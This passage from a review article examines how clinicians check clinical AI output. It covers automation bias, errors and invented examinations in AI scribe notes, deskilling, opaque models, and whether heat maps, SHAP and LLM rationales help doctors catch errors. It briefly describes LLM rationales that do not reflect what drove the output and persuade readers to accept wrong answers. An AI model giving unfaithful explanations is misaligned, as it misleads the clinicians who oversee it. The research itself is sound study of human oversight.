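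An LLM's fluent text may make its errors harder for clinicians to catch. People often judge a colleague's competence partly by how clearly she explains herself, and an LLM explains a wrong diagnosis as clearly as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A test would need to present the same wrong advice in both polished and clumsy prose.

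Chanda and colleagues came closest, though they studied citations rather than style. When CORA gave a wrong answer to a question the physician had answered correctly, the physician resisted it in 23 of 25 decisions if none of the sources seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers seemed well supported, so the questions with persuasive sources may also have been harder. Still, a passage about the right disease can appear to prove an answer when it does not.

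Another explanation is that errors are too rare to keep people alert. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians' vigilance declined because most of the drafts were fine. If so, better software would make each remaining error more likely to be missed, because a doctor who has read 200 accurate drafts has little reason to expect an error in the next one. None of these experiments varied how often errors occurred, so they didn't test this idea. Errors were also fairly common in all of them. Biro's physicians missed most of the errors even though four of the 18 drafts they read were faulty.

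Time pressure mattered less than Rosbach's group had expected. The experts made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown, and they abandoned a correct judgment 19 times in 280 both with and without it. Under the countdown, however, they gave the software's estimates more weight, and when they followed it to a wrong answer, they missed the true percentage by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 without the countdown. Nineteen cases are too few to rule out an effect on frequency, and a countdown doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of having to finish a day's specimens. Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, which is more than most clinics allow, so haste can't fully explain why clinicians miss AI errors.

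Omissions should be especially hard to catch because they leave nothing on the page to check. A similar problem arises when image-reading software fails to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the share of cancers radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those cancers less.

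The evidence on written text is less clear. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs that check a scribe's note against the transcript of the consultation. The LLMs usually scored a flawed note lower than a clean version of it when the researchers had added or altered something, but did little better than chance when the researchers had removed a fact. Biro's physicians, as Fox and colleagues point out, caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. But Biro's experiment included only four errors, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Such a difference would matter because omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three published audits of AI scribes.

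### Loss of skill

Clinicians need their own skill to notice that software is wrong, and regular use of the software might erode that skill. The main evidence comes from four colonoscopy centers in Poland, which introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centers then used the AI only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without it before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

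The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a specialist's review of the study, Zhou (2025) considers the observational design its main weakness. The researchers adjusted for several differences between the patients in the two periods, but others may remain. It is also unclear whether the later patients who had an examination without AI were selected at random. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they look for adenomas. A few rushed weeks could lower detection without any loss of skill.

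According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Perhaps the software did not help much, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If they had fewer, part of the fall in detection without AI was also due to the change in patients rather than lost skill. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, which carry the most risk, per examination in both periods.

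Even if the decline is real, three months is a short time to lose a skill practiced for decades, so lapses of attention seem a more likely cause. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports the study's suggestion that continuous exposure to AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled less far across the screen when the software was running. A doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the picture could recover the habit fairly quickly, unlike one who never acquired it.

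Trainees are therefore the greater worry. Scientific American also describes a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group scored 50% on a quiz about the task, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code. Medicine has little comparable evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, found that few mentioned the loss of skill and none evaluated it systematically over time. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, says the study needs confirmation.

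### From vignettes to real patients

Experiments with planted errors can show that clinicians miss errors under known conditions, and that wrong advice causes their mistakes. They can't show how often errors get through in a clinic, and it's unclear whether they overstate or understate how well clinicians catch them.

Some differences between these experiments and ordinary practice make participants more likely to catch errors. They know that they are being studied, they see far more errors than they would with a good product, and they have no other patients waiting. Other differences make errors less likely to be caught. A vignette contains only what its author wrote, so a doctor can't ask the child's mother another question or notice that the child is breathing oddly. She also has less reason to be careful, because nobody gets hurt if she is wrong. She has used the software for only an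 hour, whereas a doctor who has used it for a year may know which of its statements to distrust. In practice, pharmacists, nurses and patients can also catch errors, but these experiments don't include them.

Most studies of real care have not measured how often clinicians catch AI errors. *From authoring to editing*, an October 2026 article on how trainees should use AI scribes, notes that human checking works only if the reviewer is competent and the review actually happens, and that "the published evidence speaks to neither." Researchers have concentrated on how much time scribes save and whether doctors feel less burdened.

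Doctors' own reports are the next best source. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% corrected nearly everything the scribe produced, while 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. Errors were more common when several people were in the room or the patient had a complicated history. If these estimates are right, errors in scribes' notes are too common for declining vigilance to be the main danger. But a survey can count only the errors that doctors notice, so a doctor who barely reads her notes will report few errors.

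A hospital pilot has the same limitation. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Physicians rated 356 of these for omissions, invented details and other errors, including how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. This is a sensible way to learn what goes wrong with the software, but it doesn't measure how many errors the raters missed.

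Doctors tend to describe the memorable errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) reports that a scribe in a Dutch-speaking clinic turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care," and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. Anyone who reads such a note will notice the error. Fox and colleagues found a more dangerous kind of error when they audited three commercial scribes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. A sentence saying that the patient's abdomen was soft looks normal, so a doctor signing the note hours later has to remember that she never saw the patient to catch the error.

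Comparing drafts with the signed versions seems more objective, but *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) notes that few researchers have done it. In real pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts but edited nearly all of those before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026). That is much more editing than Biro saw, which suggests that the simulation exaggerated how often doctors send drafts untouched. But edits are an unreliable sign of checking, since several of Biro's physicians edited faulty drafts and left the errors in place.

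To measure the catch rate properly, researchers would need a recording of the consultation, the draft and the signed note. They could find the errors by comparing the draft with the recording, then check whether those errors remain in the signed note. They would also have to follow the note afterward. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that clinicians copy signed notes into later ones and that other AI tools summarize them, so a small error can spread through a patient's record. Each later reader has another chance to catch the error, but by then a doctor has signed the note it came from.

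## Why does opacity make checking harder, and do explanations help?

A doctor who doubts a colleague's diagnosis can ask how he reached it, but she usually can't ask clinical AI. Any explanation the software gives may have little to do with how it produced its output. This matters most when she disagrees with the output and has to work out whether she or the software is wrong.

### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

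Software can be opaque because its developer keeps its workings secret, because the user lacks the training to understand them, or because they are too complex for anyone to follow. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, take this division from work by Burrell. Each source obstructs a different part of a review.

Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, describe a hypothetical case in which a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department feeling unwell, tired and slightly confused. Triage software rates her as unlikely to deteriorate from sepsis, so senior doctors see other patients first. Hours later she goes into septic shock. The software gives a lot of weight to a fast heart rate, but she takes beta-blockers, which slow the heart. The hospital can't find out why her confusion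 counted for so little, because the vendor refuses to disclose how the model weights its inputs.

Secrecy therefore makes it harder to check the input data and to investigate afterward. If the triage staff had known how much depended on heart rate, they might have looked at her drug list.

A doctor who hasn't been taught what a score means, or which patients it works poorly for, can't judge how much weight to give it against her own opinion. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, favor teaching clinicians about AI but point out that the medical curriculum is already crowded. They also doubt that more information will always help, because the more complex a system is, the more a user has to read to understand its output, and eventually the explanation is too long for anyone to absorb.

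When a doctor and an AI program disagree, the program's complexity makes it hard to find out why. Durán and Jongsma imagine stopping a program partway through its work. Nobody could say how it had reached that state or what it would do next, because people calculate too slowly and remember too little to follow it. Even a developer with all the code is not much better off than the doctor. Contracts or laws can require companies to disclose how a program works, and training can help people understand it better, but a network with millions of settings would still be too complex to follow.

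Smith and colleagues add that software which keeps learning may give a different recommendation tomorrow for the same patient, so a doctor's experience with it can go out of date. That is much less of a problem if the software changes only when the developer releases an update.

### A valuable surprise or an error

Hospitals buy AI because it is supposed to find things that clinicians miss, but they tell clinicians to double-check it because it makes errors. Smith and colleagues describe the result as a no-win dilemma. When the software recommends something a doctor did not expect, it may have picked up a pattern she overlooked or it may be wrong, and she cannot inspect its reasoning to find out which. If the patient is harmed, she is at fault whether she followed a wrong recommendation or rejected a right one.

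A hypothetical example shows how hard the doctor's position is. Suppose she and a program each answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients. She answers correctly for 850 and the program for 900, and their errors are independent.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 765 | 135 |
| Software wrong | 85 | 15 |

The doctor and the software disagree about 220 patients. The software is right about 135 of them (61%), and the doctor is right about the other 85, even though the software is more accurate overall. If she always defers to the software, 900 patients get the right answer. To do better than that, she has to recognize enough of the 85 cases where she is right without overriding the software in too many of the 135 where it is right. A colleague's reasons would help her do this, but opaque software doesn't give any.

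Smith and colleagues conclude that a clinician who had to bear all the responsibility would be justified in refusing to use the software, because only refusing would keep her patients safe and protect her professionally. The claim about protecting her is more convincing than the claim about patient safety. In the example, a doctor who refused to use the software would be wrong about 150 patients instead of 100, but there would be no record of the output she had ignored.

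The dilemma is also weaker where a clinician can test the output directly, as when a radiologist looks again at a marked spot. It is much stronger for forecasts, such as the triage software's low score. Staff had nothing to look at to check that score, and by the time it proved wrong, the patient was in shock.

### Disagreeing with software and with a colleague

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, start with a disagreement between two doctors. The doctors are peers, with similar training and the same evidence, so each should give the other's view as much weight as her own and become less confident. They can then exchange reasons. One may have noticed something in the history that the other missed, or they may agree that they need another test. Either way, the doctor in charge ends up with a reason for her decision.

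A doctor who disagrees with diagnostic software can give it her reasons, but it will not respond to them. She also can't usefully adjust its settings until the result looks sensible, because that would only confirm what she already thought. Kempt and Nagel argue that this shifts the burden of proof onto her. She is not allowed to ignore the software, since the hospital uses it to check her, but her only arguments against it are the reasons it has already failed to take into account.

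They compare her to a doctor whose colleague gives a different diagnosis and then dies before he can explain it. In their view she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, however good his record was, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it. Most doctors would still take his diagnosis seriously enough to examine the patient again. His record is evidence that something may be wrong with her diagnosis, but she can't tell from it what to look for.

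Kempt and Nagel therefore propose a "rule of disagreement," under which a doctor must ask another physician if the software contradicts her diagnosis but doesn't have to do anything more if it agrees.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement between the doctor and the software needs justifying too. They may have reached the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, and the doctor can't find out whether they did. If agreement also called for a second physician, every patient would need one, and the software would make diagnosis slower.

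On the invented numbers, Kempt and Nagel seem right to treat the two situations differently, provided that the errors are independent. The doctor and the software agree about 780 patients, and both are wrong about only 15 of them, or 2%. But if the doctor were also wrong about half of the 100 patients the software got wrong, the two would agree about 850 patients and be wrong about 50 of them, or 6%. Jongsma and Sand have reason to worry about shared errors like these, and a hospital could measure how common they are. They will be more common if the doctor looks at the output first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) expect some physicians to do that and then work backward to a matching diagnosis. They think software that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis would prevent this.

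The rule would also send 220 of the 1,000 patients to a second physician, who may be hard to find at night in a small hospital.

### How software produces explanations

Developers have tried to offer doctors something closer to the reasons a colleague would give, commonly through heat maps for images, feature weights for scores, and written rationales from LLMs.

A heat map (or saliency map) colors the parts of an image that most affect the output. In the simplest version, a program takes the network's score S for a finding such as "malignant" and calculates how much S would change if the brightness x of each pixel i changed very slightly:

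$$h_i = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

It then gives the brightest colors to the pixels with the largest values. A refinement called SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps into one that is less speckled.

A map like this can show the endocrinologist from the thyroid case that the software responded to the nodule rather than the edge of the picture, but not whether it responded to the nodule's outline, its texture or a measuring mark left on the image. The map can also omit something important. If specks of calcium have already pushed the score close to its maximum, changing them slightly makes almost no difference, so the map leaves them dark, even though removing them would reverse the result.

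Feature weights show how much each item in a patient's record contributed to a score. One method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the record and runs the software on all of them. It then fits a simple formula to the results, with the copies closest to the real record counting most, and presents the weights in that formula as the explanation. The formula only approximates how the software behaves on records similar to that patient's, and a second run with different random copies can produce different weights.

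Another method, SHAP, measures how much the output changes when a feature is added, and averages the change over every possible order of adding the features. Suppose sepsis software gives a risk of 10% when it has no information about heart rate or confusion, 20% with a fast heart rate alone, 10% with confusion alone and 40% with both. Adding the heart rate first raises the risk by 10 points, and adding it second raises it by 30, so its SHAP value is 20. Confusion adds nothing if it comes first and 20 points if it comes second, so its value is 10. The two values correctly add up to the total rise of 30 points. But a doctor who reads "confusion: +10" will probably think that confusion raises the risk by itself, when in this software it does so only in combination with a fast heart rate.

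Ibrahim and Hudson warn that LIME and SHAP can be unstable or unfaithful to the model, and that people can manipulate them. Yet such a tool might have helped in their own case. If it had listed the patient's normal heart rate as the main contributor to her low score, anyone who knew she took beta-blockers could have seen that the score was unreliable. The doctor would have supplied the medical reason herself, which fits Kempt and Nagel's view that these methods let a doctor interpret the software but do not give her reasons for its output. LIME and SHAP describe the correlations the software has learned.

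An LLM writes a rationale word by word, like any other text. If it gives the diagnosis first, it then produces a rationale that fits that diagnosis, much as the obstetrician who wanted to play golf looked up respectable reasons after making his decision. If it writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning can affect the diagnosis, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. But the written reasoning may leave out other things that affected the diagnosis. For example, a line in the referral saying that another doctor suspects cancer might tip the model toward cancer and never appear in the rationale. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models' explanations did not match what drove their decisions.

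All three kinds of explanation look convincing partly because they use findings doctors already care about, such as a shadow on a lung or a high lactate. An October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warns that such explanations can make a system seem more interpretable than it is. Durán and Jongsma object that the program that draws the heat map is opaque too, so a doctor who trusts the map is still relying on a system whose workings are hidden.

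Researchers can test an explanation without understanding the program that made it. They can blank out the part of an image that the explanation highlights, or delete the symptom that a written rationale relies on, and see whether the output changes. These tests can show which explanation methods deserve some trust, but a busy doctor will seldom have time to run one.

### What explanations do to doctors' decisions

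Even an unfaithful explanation could be useful if it helped doctors tell right outputs from wrong ones. Trials of whether heat maps do this have had conflicting results.

The best-known early trial found that explanations gave little protection against biased AI predictions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in people aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, and biased predictions with explanatory heat maps lowered it by 9.1. The difference between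 the two drops was too small to rule out chance.

In a study by Senoner and colleagues, described in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026), radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with software that showed a heat map alongside its prediction than with the same kind of prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review of imaging research, describes a study in which a map helped less. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs, first unaided, then with an AI prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant. The map had little left to add because the neurosurgeons had already seen the scan and the prediction.

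The difference may arise because a map shows a doctor where to look. This helps if she is searching an X-ray for a lesion, because she can judge the marked area for herself. The map is much less useful for revealing that a model has been using age as a sign of pneumonia.

Written rationales give doctors more reasoning to check, but that reasoning can also persuade them. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, all of which diagnosed the same 20 published cases and typed their answers in their own words. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats, which were a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, and step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those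 without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists to catch the model's errors. Their figures on wrong advice support this only in part:

| What the radiologists saw | Followed a wrong diagnosis that came with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 30.6% |
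| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses | 80.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning looks much better than the list, but radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with it as with a bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (16 cases out of 20, against 15), so the radiologists who saw its reasoning had better advice to follow. Their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. The researchers argue that this also removed the cases in which the format mattered most. The experiment had only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, too few to settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

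The figure for lists is more worrying because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists don't consider a sixth.

A study by Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, compared good rationales with poor ones. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with the help of an LLM. In one arrangement, GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, the older GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time.

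Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). An odds ratio multiplies the odds, not the percentage. If readers had been rejecting 20% of correct suggestions, better rationales would lower that to about 16%. If they had been accepting 40% of incorrect ones, better rationales would raise that to about 53%.

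Two of the cases show how a detailed rationale can help or mislead. For a 61-year-old man with diabetes, a cough and breathlessness, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, and cited a ring-shaped sign on his CT scans and fast-growing cavities. Three of the five readers had first chosen something else, but all five chose mucormycosis after seeing the model's answer. For a 50-year-old woman with a lump in her chest wall, the model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and described a well-defined mass that took up contrast dye strongly but unevenly. Four of five readers accepted this, but she had a solitary fibrous tumor, which can look much the same. A reader can confirm that every feature in such a rationale is on the scan and still miss the error, because the features fit both diagnoses.

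In Song's study, readers with more expertise were less likely to accept incorrect suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). The model's confidence was also associated with better decisions. However, the researchers appear to have graded the rationales the models wrote, instead of giving readers a good and a poor rationale for the same suggestion. A wrong suggestion with a good rationale may therefore have come from a harder case.

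*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, but it also notes over-reliance when explanations were very reassuring. According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026), an explanation can direct the user's search toward evidence that fits the model's answer. This may have happened in the case of the woman with the chest wall tumor. A sentence about what would distinguish a sarcoma from a fibrous tumor would have helped her readers more than a fuller description of what they could already see.

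### Can tested reliability take the place of explanation?

Doctors often use treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a theory about how the disease spread, and only clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, a hospital should find out whether software works but does not need to know how it works.

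Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor is justified in believing opaque software's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, a view they call computational reliabilism. She can learn whether it does from four kinds of evidence: tests against known answers and real data, checks that the results don't depend on some quirk of the model, the record of past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts. Insight into the model's workings is useful further evidence, but they think it is never enough by itself. They point out that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, though few could explain how the scanners work.

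Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, respond to the charge that preferring explainable software to more accurate software is a "lethal prejudice." They argue that clinicians may prefer software they can interpret, which gives designers a reason to build it. This point is more practical than philosophical, but it matters because a more accurate program won't help patients if doctors ignore it.

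A program's overall reliability is a good reason to install it but a poorer guide to what a doctor should do when she disagrees with it, because disagreements are not a random sample of its outputs. The software in the invented example was right about 90% of all patients but only 61% of those about whom the doctor disagreed. The hospital would help her more by publishing the 61% figure than the 90%, though it wouldn't tell her which kind of disagreement she was having. The comparison with MRI also fails here, because a patient's movement visibly blurs the scan, whereas a wrong risk score looks exactly like a right one.

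A program can also reliably answer a slightly different question from the one the doctor is asking. Smith and colleagues describe software, never used in a hospital, that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was accurate for the patients in its training data, because hospitals sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. A doctor who sent such a patient home because of the low score would have denied them the care that kept their risk low. Testing the software on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed its accuracy without revealing this danger, but anyone who could see that it counted asthma as protective would have noticed the problem.

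This is the strongest argument for interpretable models, and it applies to developers and the people who approve software at least as much as to the treating doctor. Developers and approvers have time to examine a model's weights before anyone relies on it.

Durán and Jongsma do not claim that reliability justifies following an output. They describe software that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and still disagree about what was best for the baby.

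Ibrahim and Hudson want programs to explain more when the risk is higher. An opaque program that predicts who will miss a clinic appointment is harmless enough, but software for emergency triage should let staff examine its reasoning. They accept that an opaque system isn't automatically wrong to use. But triage is also where a more accurate opaque program could save the most lives, and clear reasons don't help a patient who dies because the interpretable program missed her sepsis. If the two kinds of program perform about equally well, hospitals should choose the one they can inspect. If the opaque one is more accurate, a hospital has to compare how many more patients would die with the interpretable program against how many errors its staff would catch by seeing the reasons. The trials of explanations suggest that staff may catch few errors this way.

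### What a clinician can tell a harmed patient

In England, health care organizations have a statutory duty of candor. As Ibrahim and Hudson describe it, they must tell patients what happened in a serious safety incident, apologize and give an account of the known facts. The law does not expect them to know everything. Ibrahim and Hudson think doctors also owe patients an account of how they reached a decision, and that opaque software can make this impossible. They distinguish between a hospital that has not yet found out why something went wrong and one that uses a system whose design prevents anyone from finding out.

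They think a meaningful explanation would tell the patient which clinical features drove the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and how often the software is wrong for patients like her. They do not expect a doctor to recite the settings of a neural network.

In the paper's sepsis case, the hospital could say more than the paper suggests. A doctor could honestly tell the woman that software had rated her risk as low, that the staff had relied on the rating, and that senior doctors saw her later than they should have. The doctor could also explain that beta-blockers had probably hidden a warning sign, and that the staff knew about her confusion and could have acted on it whatever the score was. If the hospital has measured how many cases of sepsis the software misses, the doctor could tell her that too. Most of this concerns what people did, and no trade secret prevents the doctor from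 saying it.

She could not say why the software gave the confusion so little weight. She should admit this and say whether the company won't disclose the reason or nobody knows it, because in the first case the patient might reasonably want to challenge the company. She should also not present a heat map or an LLM's rationale as the reason for the output, because it may not be. If she uses one, she can describe it as a rough indication of what affected the result.

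Doctors' own judgments are partly opaque, so it might seem unfair to expect this much of AI. A doctor who explains why she sent a patient home may sincerely give a reason that occurred to her only afterward. Ibrahim and Hudson answer that people can at least question her, compare her account with her notes and ask what she would have done if the patient had been older. These checks have some value, but they are less reliable than Ibrahim and Hudson imply.

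A hospital can run software again, an advantage they don't mention. Staff could enter the woman's record with a faster heart rate, as she might have had without the beta-blockers, and see whether the score would have triggered a senior review. They could also remove the confusion from her record and see whether the score changed. The hospital can run both tests without the vendor's secrets, but it needs the original inputs and the version of the software that was running that night, so it has to arrange to keep them before anyone is harmed.

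## When does human checking improve decisions, and how can it be made better?

A clinician who checks AI output can correct errors, but she can also introduce them by changing outputs that were right. Whether her checking helps depends on how often she does each and how often the software is wrong.

### The condition for useful checking

Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Checking reduces the number of errors only if she removes more than she adds:

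$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f$$

To count toward d, she has to reach the right answer. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another leaves the total unchanged.

Suppose she corrects 40% of errors and wrongly changes only 2% of correct outputs. Per 1,000 cases, this would happen:

| Software's error rate | Errors before checking | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
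| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | about 20 | about 32 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 |

The checker removes as many errors as she adds when the software's error rate is f/(d + f), where d is the share of errors she corrects and f is the share of correct outputs she spoils. Here f is one in 50, and that rate is about 4.8%. If the software is more accurate than that, she adds more errors than she removes. At an error rate of 1%, she would have to spoil fewer than about one correct output in 250 to reduce errors overall.

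Telling clinicians to be more suspicious can make decisions worse, because they may also become more suspicious of correct outputs. Suppose a warning raised the share of wrong outputs they correct (d) to 60%, but also raised the share of correct outputs they wrongly override (f) to 6%. At an AI error rate of 5%, checking would then remove 30 errors and add 57 per 1,000 cases.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors are as well as how many there are. At an error rate of 2%, checking still does more good than harm if the eight errors it removes are, on average, more than about two and a half times as harmful as the 20 it adds. Patients are better off, for example, if one of the eight is a missed case of ketoacidosis and the 20 are needless blood tests.

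The benefit of human checking needs to be calculated separately for diagnoses and for judgments about what patients value. Software that gets 98% of diagnoses right may be wrong much more often about what patients want, and a clinician can correct many of those errors by asking the patient.

### AI alone and clinicians with AI

The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues provides real values for d and f. Physicians answered correctly in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI system, CORA, was wrong, and incorrectly in about 67 of the 644 where it was right. That makes d about 34% and f about 10%, so the physicians' review added more than twice as many errors as it removed. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, compared with 82.6% for the physicians using it. With the same d and f, CORA would have had to be wrong on about 24% of the questions for their review to break even.

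A trial of diagnosis gave a less decisive result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to work through up to six written cases in an hour. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyze each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticize every diagnosis that either had listed. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first using ordinary references, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

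| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis after answering | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

GPT-4's small lead over the physicians who used it could easily be due to chance, especially as its score is based on 30 answers to six cases. Using GPT-4 clearly improved the physicians' performance, but there is no sign that their involvement improved on GPT-4's answers alone.

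Everett and colleagues report that in an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians who used an ordinary chatbot did significantly worse than the chatbot alone and no better than physicians without it. They credit their own physicians' improvement to the collaborative design. The design probably helped, but their participants were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

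All these comparisons overstate how well AI works alone, because somebody had already examined the patients and decided which findings to include in the written case. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer errors on such cases. Physicians would then have fewer errors to correct, but just as many chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### When AI checks the clinician

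The condition also applies when software reviews a doctor's answers, with e as the doctor's error rate. Doctors were wrong more often than the software in these experiments, so a software checker has more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to spoil than a doctor checking the software.

Everett and colleagues had some physicians answer before seeing the AI's analysis, and scored their final diagnoses and next steps out of four points before and after the AI's review. Scores rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The gains were also larger than the losses. Scores rose by at least two points in 29 of the 52 cases, while 11 of the 12 falls were by one point. Some physicians may have improved just by looking at the case again, and the trial could not separate this effect from the AI's help.

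The AI's check was not independent, though, because physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the model did not always follow instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the prompt included them, compared with 3% when it did not. A doctor who saw her own diagnoses in the model's list might take this as confirmation. Developers could avoid the problem by running the model on the case alone and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

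### Answering before seeing the output

Kempt and Nagel wanted doctors to commit to a diagnosis before the software responded. There is a good reason for this, since doctors who see the software's answer first may anchor on it. But the trial's results give this design little support. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored three points higher overall than those who saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. They also scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps, which was probably not due to chance.

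The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 was better than the physicians at these cases, so the arrangement that gave it more influence produced better answers. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in its output, so their trial can't show which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong. A doctor who has already answered will notice more disagreements, but she may also defend her answer when it is wrong, so both d and f could rise. Answering first therefore makes more sense when the software is about as accurate as its users than when it is much more accurate.

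Answering before seeing the AI's output is also not enough by itself. The dermatology physicians all did this, and some still gave up correct answers when CORA was wrong.

### A warning for each case

A warning that singles out doubtful outputs could raise d without raising f. Qazi, Ali and colleagues had measured the damage done by flawed advice in their first trial, and in June 2026 they posted the results of a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

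Physicians in the treatment group saw a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown as a traffic light. According to the trial's registered plan, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate the recommendation, and their average would set the color. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three ratings were 100%. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

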